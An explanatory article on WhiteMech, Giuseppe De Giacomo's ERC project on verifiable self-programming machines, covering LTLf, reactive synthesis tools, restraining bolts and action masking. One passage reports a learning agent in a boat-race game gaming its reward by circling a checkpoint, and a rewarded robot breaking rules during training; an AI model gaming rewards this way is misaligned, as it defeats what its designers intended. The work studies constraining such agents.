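# WhiteMech: Giuseppe De Giacomo's ERC project on white-box self-programming mechanisms

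## The grant, the team and the ideas the project starts from

WhiteMech, short for White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms, was a computer science research project that Giuseppe De Giacomo led from 2019 to 2025, first at Sapienza University of Rome and then at the University of Oxford. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, supported it with an Advanced Grant of about €2.5 million. The project studied self-programming, a machine's ability to compute a new course of action for itself when its goal or circumstances change. "White-box" means that people must still be able to understand and oversee what the machine does. "Mechanism" covers factory equipment, robots, smart objects and the software that runs a company's procedures.

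### Hand-written rules and the white-box alternative

The proposal starts from the observation that machine vision, language understanding and mobile robot arms have improved quickly, while programmers still hand-write the rules that decide what a machine does next. De Giacomo describes the situation this way in the summary in *Studying self-programmable AI devices*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

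A hand-written rule works when its author foresaw the situation. If twenty things can independently go wrong in a warehouse, from a blocked aisle to a flat battery, they can combine in more than a million ways, too many for a team to go through one by one. In CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an article on the project's results, De Giacomo calls it "simply too costly and error-prone" to have software engineers list and handle every adaptation. He considers it infeasible to work out all the adaptations beforehand when a machine deals with the physical world, or with people whose reasons for their decisions nobody has modelled.

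The proposal therefore calls for mechanisms that tailor their own behaviour to reach the goals people set, stay within safe limits while the environment changes, and follow regulations and conventions that also change over time. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's last report to the Commission, uses "self-programming" to mean producing a plan or strategy (the "program") for a goal every time conditions change. This definition does not involve the machine choosing its own goals or rewriting its planning method.

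De Giacomo nonetheless writes in the proposal that giving mechanisms this ability "carries significant risks", and that power must therefore be balanced with safety. The summary does not specify the risks, but one is that a machine that writes its program only when it needs it will run code no engineer has reviewed.

His answer is the white-box requirement that behaviour be "fully analyzable and comprehensible in human terms" at any moment and that humans oversee it. Sapienza University of Rome's *Artificial Intelligence, Active Matter and Seismic Precursors*, the announcement of the award, uses the phrase "white-box by design" and explains that it means being able to interrogate, analyse and manage the system at any time. Comprehensibility alone does not ensure oversight, which also requires someone to examine the system and have the authority to step in.

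In the later results article, De Giacomo contrasts this approach with generative AI. Generative systems also spare engineers from writing rules by hand, because they learn their solutions from data. But he says their "black-box nature" limits their use in safety-critical systems, where a wrong decision can do serious harm. WhiteMech's methods start instead from a mathematical model of the environment and of how the machine's actions affect it. When something exceptional happens, the machine computes a reaction with a formal guarantee of correctness. It does this using reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a strategy that meets a specification however the environment behaves.

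The guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model assumes. The final report describes planning as essentially "program-synthesis under assumptions", where the assumptions are the model of the world. If a crate weighs more than the model allows, the proof does not cover what happens next. The results article mentions a direction for later research in which generative AI would write the mathematical model of, say, a room, and WhiteMech's techniques would then carry out tasks in it. The planning would remain transparent, but the assumptions would come from a black box, so somebody would still have to check them.

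### The grant and the people

Sapienza University of Rome announced the award on 29 March 2019, as one of three Advanced Grants for its professors that year. Sapienza's department page, *WhiteMech*, lists the grant number as 834228 and the planned end as October 2024. The exact sum was €2,499,197 and the planned start was 1 November 2019, according to *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, a copy of the Commission's open data on the private website Opendata, web and dolomites. The last reporting period ran to 30 April 2025, half a year after the planned end.

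In between, the project moved from Italy to the UK. The University of Oxford's page *Giuseppe De Giacomo* lists him as a professor there and formerly at Sapienza. He probably moved in late 2022 or early 2023, since one of his postdoctoral researchers went from Sapienza to Oxford in January 2023 and helped teach his Oxford course on self-programming agents that term.

The proposal named three "driving applications" for grounding the theory: smart manufacturing; smart spaces, meaning rooms and buildings full of connected devices; and business process management, the software that directs the steps of an organisation's work.

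It is harder to say who belonged to the team, because acknowledgements show which papers the grant supported but not whose salaries it paid. *Stochastic service composition for LTLf reachability and safety tasks* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo, 2026) credits WhiteMech alongside two Italian projects and a British research hub. (LTLf is the logic the project uses to specify tasks.) The paper lists Marco Favorito as an employee of the Bank of Italy and Luciana Silo as a student in Italy's national doctorate in artificial intelligence.

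Personal pages are better evidence, and they confirm that two researchers worked on WhiteMech. Antonio Di Stasio's CV lists WhiteMech as the project for both of his research posts under De Giacomo, at Sapienza from July 2020 and at Oxford until July 2024. He now lectures at City, University of London. Shufang Zhu, now a lecturer at Liverpool, worked on WhiteMech as a senior research associate at Oxford, according to the staff page *Shufang Zhu*. Zhu also held a postdoctoral post at Sapienza from 2020 to 2022. The grant may well have funded that post too, but the pages do not name the funder. Both researchers specialise in synthesis.

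For the doctoral students the picture is less clear. De Giacomo supervised all of these:

- Favorito, whose thesis connects temporal logic with automata and with learning;
- Silo, who worked on manufacturing, as Sapienza University of Rome's *Luciana Silo* sets out;
- Gianmarco Parretti, who studied what an agent should do when it cannot guarantee success, the first topic in Sapienza University of Rome's *Gianmarco Parretti*;
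- Francesco Fuggitti, who took a joint doctorate at Sapienza and York University in Toronto and spent its last three years in the WhiteMech research group.

The grant did help fund some doctoral posts. Sapienza University of Rome's *ERC AdG WhiteMech PhD positions in Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) advertised places partly funded by it, jointly supervised by De Giacomo and Marco Roveri of the University of Trento. The thesis descriptions and pages of these four students don't record whether any of them held such a place, so it is safest to count them as members of De Giacomo's group whose funding is uncertain.

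Six other people recur as co-authors, but no acknowledgement or CV shows that the grant paid any of them. In the project's official publication list at CORDIS, Benjamin Aminof and Sasha Rubin share six entries, mostly with De Giacomo on the theory of synthesis and planning. Moshe Vardi of Rice University in Houston has seven. Zhu and Di Stasio both visited Vardi's group before joining De Giacomo. Yves Lespérance of York University, who co-supervised Fuggitti, has four. Massimo Mecella and Francesco Leotta share three and brought in the work on services and manufacturing. Mecella also co-supervised Silo.

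### Environment models and strategies

Planning is the branch of AI that computes a course of action towards a goal. It starts from an environment model, a formal description of what the agent can do and how the world may respond. De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo give the example of a garden robot that can clean in its initial state. After cleaning, it may be ready to clean again, or it may pass into a second state, where the next action is to empty. The robot does not choose which of these outcomes follows.

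In such a world, the robot needs a strategy because a fixed list of actions is not enough. A strategy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history. Here the rule might be to clean again after the first outcome and to empty after the second. In Parretti's thesis, a strategy is "winning" if it ensures the goal regardless of how the environment behaves.

Models of this sort come from reasoning about actions, the area of AI in which De Giacomo had made the discoveries that the proposal builds on. Researchers in this area study how to describe actions and their effects so that a program can derive what will be true after each action. In classical planning, the goal is usually just a state to reach, such as a clean garden. The final report focuses instead on tasks that also set requirements for what happens along the way, such as completing certain steps in order, reacting to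 events, and avoiding danger throughout.

### A logic for tasks that end

To state such tasks, the project borrowed from formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs. Its standard language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. Pnueli had non-terminating programs in mind, according to Favorito's *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics* (2022). A typical example is an operating system, which should eventually grant every request and never stop running. LTL formulas therefore describe infinite sequences.

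In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi introduced a variant called linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is the finite sequence of situations and actions that one execution produces. In the simplest version, each step holds one action. Suppose the garden robot's trace is clean, clean, empty, water. All the examples below are true at the first step of that trace.

| Operator | When the formula holds at a step | Example |
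| --- | --- | --- |
| next | another step follows, and the condition holds there | next clean |
| until | the second condition holds now or later, and the first holds at every step before that | clean until empty |
| eventually | the condition holds now or at some later step | eventually water |
| always | the condition holds now and at every later step | always not pluck |

Unlike in ordinary speech, "until" requires the second condition to come true by the end of the trace, so a robot that cleaned for the whole trace without emptying would fail "clean until empty". "Next" differs from its LTL counterpart because every "next" formula is false at the last step, where no step follows. If the robot waters the plants and stops, "next clean" and "next not clean" are both false at that step, while on an infinite trace exactly one of them would be true. LTLf therefore also has a "weak next", which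 is always true at the last step.

According to the final report, tasks should end because an agent should be ready for the next one. Given a task, it should reason on its model, synthesise a program and execute it. If tasks went on forever, the agent would reason once in its lifetime and spend the rest of it executing the result. That suits a designer who builds a controller and leaves it running, but not a machine that is supposed to do the reasoning itself. *On the Power of LTLf in Assured Autonomy* (Zhu 2022) gives the same reason, that AI agents accomplish one task after another.

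The argument works for errands but is weaker for standing obligations such as "Never enter the loading bay while people are in it," which should still apply after any single task ends. Members of the group later returned to such cases with LTLf+, an extension to infinite traces. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025), one of the papers on LTLf+, lists WhiteMech among its sources of support.

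### Automata, probabilities and learning

A program that plans for an LTLf task needs the formula as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which it can follow step by step. A DFA reads a trace and either accepts or rejects it. It has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. The DFA for "eventually water" needs two states. It starts in "not yet", moves to "done" when it reads "water", and stays there. It accepts a trace if it is in "done" when the trace ends.

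A strategy may depend on the whole history, but with the DFA running alongside, the agent needs to remember only the automaton's current state and the state of the environment. In the worst case, however, the DFA is doubly exponentially larger than the formula. For a formula of length n, its size grows on the order of 2^(2^n), which passes four billion at n = 5. Favorito adds that the translation behaves much better than its counterpart for infinite traces.

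The model so far lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds them. It consists of a finite set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Each action also has a reward or a cost. In the garden example, cleaning leaves the robot ready to clean again with probability 0.8 and sends it to the second state with probability 0.2. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the robot is still ready to clean after two cleanings in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. No strategy can guarantee that outcome, but an agent can use the MDP to compare strategies by their probability of success and their cost.

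MDPs are also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Learning gives the project a way for agents to act well when nobody knows the probabilities in advance. The proposal's summary does not mention reinforcement learning. The third field it lists, alongside AI and formal methods, is database research on "data-aware processes", procedures that depend on the data they handle. Reinforcement learning appears in Sapienza's 2019 announcement and in the later project page, University of Oxford's *White-box Self-Programming Mechanisms*. It fits the white-box aim less well than planning does, because a learned policy comes with no proof of its own. The group's best-known response is the restraining bolt, a separate component that rewards a learning agent for conforming to an LTLf specification.

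## Computing a program from a task written in logic

When a planner computes a strategy from an environment model, the strategy comes with a proof. The planner uses reactive synthesis, which either returns a winning strategy for an LTLf task or establishes that none exists. De Giacomo and Vardi worked out the LTLf version in 2015, four years before the grant. It translates the task into a DFA, treats the DFA as a game between the agent and the environment, computes the states from which the agent can force a win, and extracts the strategy.

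### A robot at a door

Suppose a robot has to go through a door. At each step the environment opens or shuts the door, and the robot sees which before it goes or waits. Going while the door is shut has no effect. The task is to eventually go while the door is open, which in LTLf is "eventually (go and open)".

The DFA for this task, like the one for "eventually water", has the states "not yet" and "done". It moves to "done" when the robot goes while the door is open.

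The solver turns the DFA into a game in which the robot picks its own move and its opponent, the environment, picks the door's position. The robot wins if the game reaches an accepting state, here "done". The solver works backwards from the accepting states, which are the first entries on a list. In each round, it adds every state from which the robot can force the game into a listed state in one step. It stops when a round adds nothing. The robot can guarantee the task if and only if the initial state is on the list.

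In the door example, the first round adds nothing, because the environment can shut the door in the state "not yet", and the play then stays in that state. Since the door may stay shut forever, no strategy wins.

Suppose the environment model rules out the door staying shut for more than two steps in a row. The game must then also track how long the door has been shut, which splits "not yet" into three states.

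| Round | State added to the list | Why the robot can win from there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | shut for the last two steps | The door has to open now, and the robot goes. |
| 2 | shut for the last step only | If the door opens, the robot goes. If not, the play reaches the state from round 1. |
| 3 | not shut at the last step (the initial state) | If the door is open, the robot goes. If not, the play reaches the state from round 2. |

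The solver adds the initial state to the list in the third round, so a winning strategy exists. It builds the strategy from the moves that put each state on the list. The robot goes if the door is open and waits if it is shut, which gets it through within three steps.

The result can depend on who moves first. Suppose the task also forbids walking into a shut door. A robot that sees the door before it moves still wins with the same strategy, but one that has to commit first, as is usual in planning, cannot win. The environment can shut the door whenever the robot goes and open it whenever the robot waits, so the robot never sees the two shut steps that would guarantee an opening.

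### The size of the automaton

Once the game has been built, Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, solve it in time proportional to its size. But the game can be large, because a DFA has to record everything about the past that could still matter.

If a panel on the door shows an n-bit code at every step, the task might require the last code to repeat an earlier one. The formula for this task needs only one short clause per bit, but the DFA must remember which codes have appeared, since any of them could come up last. There are 2^n codes and therefore 2^(2^n) possible sets of codes, which is 256 sets for three bits.

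The DFA cannot get much larger than this, because each state stands for what remains of the task, which is always some combination of the formula's parts. With n parts, at most 2^(2^n) combinations differ in meaning. Most formulas produce far fewer states, and *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata* (De Giacomo and Favorito, 2021) describes the resulting DFA as manageable in most cases.

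Every DFA also grows with the number of variables, because at each step it reads all their values at once. With twenty yes-or-no variables, it needs an entry for each of about a million combinations. Symbolic representation avoids listing them all. A binary decision diagram tests one variable at a time and merges tests that lead to the same results. For the door, it tests whether the door is open and, if so, whether the robot goes. If the robot had eighteen more sensors that this task ignores, the diagram would still need only two tests.

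Zhu and four colleagues built the first LTLf synthesizer, Syft, on such diagrams in *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017). The paper's tests showed that constructing the DFA takes most of the effort, and later tools have mainly focused on that step.

### Lydia and the project's other tools

Lydia, which De Giacomo and Favorito built with WhiteMech support, translates a formula by making a small DFA for each innermost part and combining these with standard operations on automata. For the door, it would combine the automata for "go" and "open" and then apply "eventually" to the result. After every operation, Lydia shrinks the DFA to the smallest equivalent one, and when it has several to combine, it starts with the two smallest. The intermediate automata can in theory grow even faster than doubly exponentially, but the repeated shrinking usually prevents this in practice.

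De Giacomo and Favorito tested Lydia on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Some problems were versions of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing tokens from heaps. Lydia built the DFA for a medium-sized version in 35 seconds. Lisa, an earlier tool that splits a formula only at its outermost "and", took 109 seconds. The hardest version Lydia completed took 244 seconds, and the other tools all failed on it. Lisa did better on the largest binary counters, where Lydia ran out of memory.

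People can run Lydia from the command line, from C++ or Python programs, or on a web page that draws the automaton for a formula they type in (Favorito and De Giacomo 2021, *Lydia*). WhiteMech has also published on GitHub another translator from LTLf to DFAs, libraries for handling formulas and automata, and a planner for goals that refer to the past.

### The 2025 synthesizer

Lydia builds the whole DFA before work on the game begins. Duret-Lutz, Zhu, Nir Piterman, De Giacomo and Vardi combined the two steps in ltlfsynt, the tool they presented in 2025. It translates one state at a time directly into a decision diagram and uses the diagram as the game board, so the players set one variable per move. As soon as ltlfsynt determines that a state is won or lost, it passes the result back to earlier states. It stops once the initial state is decided, without building the rest of the DFA.

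Duret-Lutz and colleagues compared ltlfsynt with seven other tools on 1,397 problems from the annual reactive synthesis competition, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory. In its best configuration, ltlfsynt solved 1,374. The runner-up, Favorito's tool Nike, solved 1,236. These totals somewhat overstate ltlfsynt's strength, because most of the problems are random combinations of smaller ones, which it can often split up and solve separately. On the 120 problems based on games, which are a harder test, ltlfsynt solved 99 and the next best tool, Cynthia, solved 40.

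The table gives some of the times, in seconds, for one of the two ltlfsynt configurations that solved the 18-bit counter. The two numbers after "Nim" set the size of the game.

| Problem | ltlfsynt | Lydia | Lisa | Nike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter, 5 bits | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 451 |
| Counter, 11 bits | 0.61 | 588 | over time | out of memory |
| Counter, 18 bits | 381 | crashed | out of memory | out of memory |
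| Nim 4-1 | 0.04 | 54 | 6.5 | 152 |
| Nim 5-1 | 0.08 | over time | 153 | over time |

The running time of ltlfsynt still grows exponentially. From 15 bits upwards, each extra bit multiplies it by between two and a half and a little over three. These tests also cover only whether a winning strategy exists. The tool can output the strategy too, but Duret-Lutz and colleagues call that part preliminary and leave ensuring its correctness to future work. This is a real gap for a project that promises formal guarantees, because the robot will execute the strategy.

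Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that ltlfsynt ranked first for LTLf in the 2025 competition. In *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, they extend it to agents that cannot observe everything. For example, a robot that cannot see a door can still get through it if the door is never shut for more than two steps in a row. The robot tries on three consecutive steps and then stops, because the door must be open on at least one of them.

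Another extension covers standing obligations, which the group writes in LTLf+. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) reports that synthesis for these tasks works about as well as ordinary LTLf synthesis.

### Doing one's best

If the door may stay shut forever, standard synthesis reports failure and returns no program, which is unhelpful because most doors eventually open. In 2021, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin developed an alternative called best-effort synthesis.

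One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. "Go when the door is open" is a best-effort strategy because it succeeds whenever the door opens. It succeeds in every case where "Ignore the first opening and go at the second" does, and also when the door opens only once, so the latter is not a best-effort strategy.

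*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) lists the main properties of best-effort synthesis. A best-effort strategy always exists. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so an agent loses nothing by asking for best effort. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis, so in the worst case any algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

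The 2021 algorithm takes both the task and the environment model as logical formulas, so its game can be doubly exponential in the size of each. This suits planning poorly, because the task is usually short and the model describes everything the robot might deal with. The 2023 version works on the planning model directly and is only singly exponential in the model's size. It solves one game in which the environment opposes the agent and another in which the environment cooperates. The final strategy follows the first game's solution where the agent can force a win, and the second's where it can win only with cooperation. Where the task is already lost, the agent can take any permitted action.

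De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu give the example of a robot that builds an arch of blocks next to a person who can always take it apart. No strategy guarantees the arch, but one that has the robot keep building will succeed if the person lets it. The researchers found that computing this kind of strategy takes only a little more work than looking for one that guarantees success. The algorithm also identifies which kind it has produced, so an operator can know whether the robot is certain to succeed or might fail.

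Best effort is a weak standard in one respect, because its definition ignores probability. If the robot must commit to one of two corridors, and the door in one opens daily and the door in the other once a year, neither choice dominates the other, so both count as best effort. Ranking them requires probabilities, which the group added in its work on manufacturing.

### Open options and new goals

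The strategies described so far achieve a single task, fixed at the start. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022) adds a second task that the agent may choose to complete. The required task is called the duty and the optional one the right. The strategy must achieve the duty and keep the right available until then.

Suppose the robot has a duty to deliver a parcel beyond the door and a right to recharge, but the only charger is on the near side. If the door can lock behind it, the robot gives up that right by going through before it has made the delivery, so it needs another route. A solver can find one by computing the states from which the robot could guarantee both tasks, then solving the delivery game within those states. Zhu and De Giacomo found that rights do not make synthesis substantially harder. An operator could presumably use the same construction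 to reserve an option for people, such as recalling the robot to its base.

In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) study goals that arrive while the agent is already at work. The agent needs a new strategy that meets both the new goal, measured from the moment it arrives, and the old goal, measured from its original start. Planning for both from scratch would be wrong because it would ignore what the agent has already done.

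The program stores the deterministic finite automaton (DFA) of every earlier goal and updates its current state as the agent acts. When a new goal arrives, the program translates only that goal, combines its DFA with the stored ones and solves the resulting game. In one test, an agent looked after a plant and received up to 30 further goals, one per step, with a limit of one hour of computing time. The program added all 30, taking an average of 9 seconds each. A version that rewrote the old goals as formulas and translated them again added 19, at an average of 155 seconds each. With ten plants, the first version added 15 goals and the second added 10. In a test with a nine-bit counter, neither version could add any.

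Of all this work, incremental synthesis comes closest to what the project means by self-programming, since the machine computes a new program in the middle of its job. If the new goal conflicts with an old one, the program detects the conflict, but De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues leave the choice of which goal to drop to future work. The paper appeared in the proceedings of ICAPS 2026, a planning conference, about a year after the grant's last reporting period. WhiteMech may still have helped to fund it, since another of the group's 2026 papers credits the grant.

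All these methods describe the world with a fixed set of yes-or-no variables, so a building with a hundred doors needs a hundred variables to record which are open. The situation calculus, a logic of actions and their effects that John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s, describes objects and relations instead. A single axiom can state that any door is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was already open and the action did not shut it.

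But the number of possible states may then be infinite, so the backward computation might never finish. Before the grant, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi had shown that verification remains possible, even with infinitely many objects, if the number of facts true at any one time stays below a fixed bound. In 2021, De Giacomo and Lespérance added environment reactions to the situation calculus, so that each action can have several outcomes the agent does not control. The situation calculus then has the same two players as the door game, the agent and the environment.

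### Wrong models and unreadable strategies

The door example also shows what can happen when the model is wrong. Suppose the door jams and stays shut for an hour. The robot that can see the door waits until somebody repairs it, then goes through. The robot that cannot see it tries to go through three times, stops and treats the task as complete. Both strategies are provably correct under the two-step assumption, but the proofs don't show which one works better when that assumption is false.

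Best-effort synthesis does not solve this problem, because it also covers only the environment behaviours that the model allows. The 2023 algorithm even counts a play as a win for the agent if the environment does something the model rules out.

People can also write the wrong formula. An engineer who means that the door keeps opening might write "always eventually open", which has that meaning on infinite traces. In LTLf, as Duret-Lutz and colleagues note, it means only that the door is open at the last step. A synthesizer will return a correct strategy for whatever formula it receives, so somebody has to check both the formula and the model without help from synthesis.

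The white-box claim is also that people can understand the behaviour. A rule such as "go when the door is open" is easy to follow, but a controller for a 12-bit counter must distinguish 4,096 values, and a list of its moves would explain very little, even though each entry is correct.

An engineer can check what the strategy would do after any given history and whether the agent can still force a win from there. In ltlfsynt, each state of the automaton carries a formula for what remains of the task, which could be used to track progress as long as the formulas stay short. Lydia's web page draws the automaton, which helps if the drawing fits on a screen.

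These features make a strategy analysable, which is an advantage over a learned policy. The project's evaluations of its synthesizers measure running time, memory and the number of problems solved, but not whether people understand the strategies. WhiteMech's software list in 2024 contained no tool for explaining a strategy, and the papers on Lydia and ltlfsynt mention no user studies. In a simple study, engineers would look at a computed strategy and try to predict the robot's next move.

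## Learning under a logical specification

Synthesis requires a model of the environment. Without one, an agent can still learn by trial and error, but it learns whatever its rewards encourage, which may not be what people want. The group's restraining bolt addresses this problem and is named after the device that limits what droids can do in *Star Wars*. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced it before the grant began. According to the project's final report, it was one of WhiteMech's lines of research, and this work influenced the plans for TAILOR, a European AI research network.

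### How a restraining bolt works

The agent and the bolt have separate sensors. For example, a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party can sense where it is and where the food and the guests are, and it earns a reward for each delivery. Its owner wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this requires each guest's identity, age and earlier servings, which the bolt can sense but the robot cannot.

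The bolt runs the DFA of an LTLf formula on its own sensor readings. At each step it sends the robot the DFA's current state and, if the DFA accepts, an extra reward. The designer needs only a rough idea of how large the robot's usual rewards are, to scale the extra reward suitably, and doesn't need a model of the environment or of the robot's internals.

A smaller task shows why the robot needs the DFA's state as well as the reward. The robot starts in the middle of a row of five cells, with a red cell at the left end and a blue one at the right. It senses its position but not the colours. The task is "visit red, then blue", which is written "eventually (red and eventually blue)" in LTLf. The DFA has the states "nothing yet", "red visited" and "done".

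If the robot chooses its moves by position alone, it cannot learn this task, because in the middle cell it has to go left the first time and right the next. Adding the DFA's state to its input distinguishes the two visits. There are 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of cell and DFA state, and the next pair depends only on the current pair and the robot's move. The pairs are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

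Suppose the bolt gives a reward of 10 for completing the task, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth. The shortest route takes six steps, so going left at the start is worth 10 × 0.9^5 = 5.90. The table gives the value of each move in the middle cell, assuming the robot moves optimally afterwards.

| DFA state | Go left | Go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing yet | 5.90 | 4.78 |
| red visited | 7.29 | 9.00 |

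The robot does not know these values at first. It estimates them by trying both moves many times.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this reduction holds in general, so the best policy for the pairs also earns the most total reward in the original problem. One step of the proof requires that, given the agent's state and the DFA's state, the bolt's current readings do not help to predict the next ones. Fixed colours satisfy this condition. But if the red cell counted only while a lamp was on, and the lamp switched on or off at every step, the condition would fail, because the pair does not show whether the lamp is on.

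### Bricks, colours and drinks

De Giacomo and colleagues trained agents in simulators with Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm. To speed up learning, they gave out part of the bolt's reward early, as the agent progressed through the DFA. Two of their tests used Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball to remove bricks. Two others used Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid, with three cells for each of seven colours.

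| Agent | What the bolt asked for | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout paddle that can also fire, 4 × 6 bricks | clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout paddle that only moves, 4 × 5 bricks | clear the columns from left to right | 1 hour |
| Sapientino robot that moves in four directions | visit two cells of each colour, with the colours in a set order | 3 minutes |
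| Sapientino robot that has to turn | visit all three cells of each colour, with the colours in a set order | 1 hour |
| Party robot with two guests | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

All five agents learned to meet their bolt's specification, and the party robot needed only about a minute. De Giacomo and colleagues set each time limit long enough for the agent to find a policy that met the specification, which makes the perfect record less impressive. The tests are better evidence that the parts are interchangeable. The same bolt worked for both Breakout paddles, which had to learn different ways of playing, and the Sapientino agent also learned ten Minecraft tasks with a different bolt. WhiteMech has published a Sapientino simulator and a framework for learning temporal goals on GitHub.

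Outside a simulator, the bolt's sensors can be wrong. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest using face-recognition software to identify guests and determine their ages. If the software mistook a fifteen-year-old for an adult, the bolt would reward the robot for serving that guest a beer.

### From incentives to restrictions

Even with perfect sensors, a bolt only changes the agent's rewards. During training, the party robot has to try serving the wrong drinks before it learns not to. After training, it may still break the rule if doing so brings more reward than the bolt gives for obeying it, or if no policy can satisfy the specification. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't guarantee compliance during or after training. Researchers could verify a trained policy with a model of how the agent's actions affect what the bolt senses, but one advantage of the bolt was that it didn't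 need such a model.

They also treat the learning agent "essentially as a black box", so people can read the specification but not necessarily the policy. This meets only part of WhiteMech's white-box requirement.

A later remedy removes forbidden actions instead of making them less rewarding. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023), by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues including De Giacomo, introduced it, and *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), which WhiteMech partly funded, develops it. A mask gives each action a formula about the past, and the agent can choose the action only while its formula is true. The party robot can serve a snack only if it is holding one, is next to a guest, and has not already served that guest a snack. Checking a formula requires only the current readings and the truth values of the formula's parts one step earlier, however long the party has lasted.

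Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent with a mask never violates these formulas, in training or afterwards, and can still learn the best policy among those that comply. They compared masks with bolts at a simulated party with four guests, in ten runs of 4,000 rounds each. The robot with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. The robot with the mask could not break them and learned the whole job faster, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

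Another test used a boat-race game in which an agent can collect points by sailing back and forth over one checkpoint. An ordinary learning agent did that and made no net progress around the track. With a mask that allowed moves only in the right direction after each checkpoint, the agent completed laps.

The drawback is that an engineer has to work out when each action is safe. In one example, a water tank's level must stay below 100 litres, and its valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. The mask lets the agent open the valve only at 93 litres or less, presumably because up to six litres can flow in during those three seconds. An older method, shielding, computes such limits automatically by solving a game much like the one in synthesis. But it requires a simplified model of the environment, and building the shield can take doubly exponential time in the size of the specification.

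Some rules are also hard to write as temporal formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes LTL as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suitable for legal or ethical norms. This matters for WhiteMech because its proposal promised machines that follow changing regulations and conventions.

### When outcomes depend on the past

With a bolt, the reward can depend on the whole history, but the environment is still an MDP from the agent's point of view. Many environments are not MDPs in this sense. For example, a machine may fail only after its tenth use, although it looks the same after every use.

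*Regular Decision Processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019) proposed a model for such cases. In a regular decision process, the next outcome and the reward can both depend on the whole history, but a finite automaton can track everything that matters. For the machine, the automaton only has to count to ten. The model excludes processes that need unlimited memory, such as one whose next outcome depends on whether successes have outnumbered failures since the start.

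If somebody supplies the automaton, the agent can pair the automaton's state with what it observes, as with the bolt. Otherwise the agent has to learn the automaton too. Abadi and Brafman (2020) were the first to try this, in *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes*, by grouping histories that led to similar outcomes. This is difficult because any particular long history is rare.

Ronca and De Giacomo (2021) illustrate this in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* with a corridor two cells wide. An enemy guards each column, and the agent earns a reward whenever it picks the free cell. Suppose each enemy is in the upper cell with probability 0.6, and that probability switches between 0.6 and 0.4 every time the agent hits an enemy. In a corridor of 20 columns, any single history has probability at most 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. But the automaton needs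 only 40 states, because it records just the column and which of the two probabilities applies.

Ronca and De Giacomo's algorithm acts at random, collects episodes and learns a probabilistic automaton from them, pooling all the histories that lead to the same state. It then turns the automaton into an MDP and solves it. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within ε of optimal, and that the number of steps grows only polynomially with 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and several quantities that describe the process. These are the number of actions, the number of automaton states, the largest reward, the discounting of later rewards, and three less familiar quantities.

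| Quantity | What it measures | In the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reachability, ρ | how likely random actions are to reach the hardest-to-reach state | 0.5 |
| distinguishability, μ | how much the two most similar states differ in what follows them | 0.1 |
| degree of determinism, η | the probability of the rarest possible observation after an action | 0.4 |

They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this with a shorter list if learning noisy parity functions, a problem on which some cryptography relies, is hard.

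Polynomial growth does not make the numbers small. If the agent knows an upper limit n on the number of automaton states, the expected number of actions is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

(A·n·Σ) / (ρ·η) × (1/μ² + n²·Σ²·A²·R² / ((1 − γ)^6·ε²))

Here A is the number of actions, Σ the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward, R the largest reward, and γ the discount factor. For the 20-column corridor, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10^20 actions. If the agent does not know n, the bound grows with 1/ε^10 instead of 1/ε², so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 1,000 instead of four. The theorem rules out exponential growth but gives little indication of how long training will take in practice.

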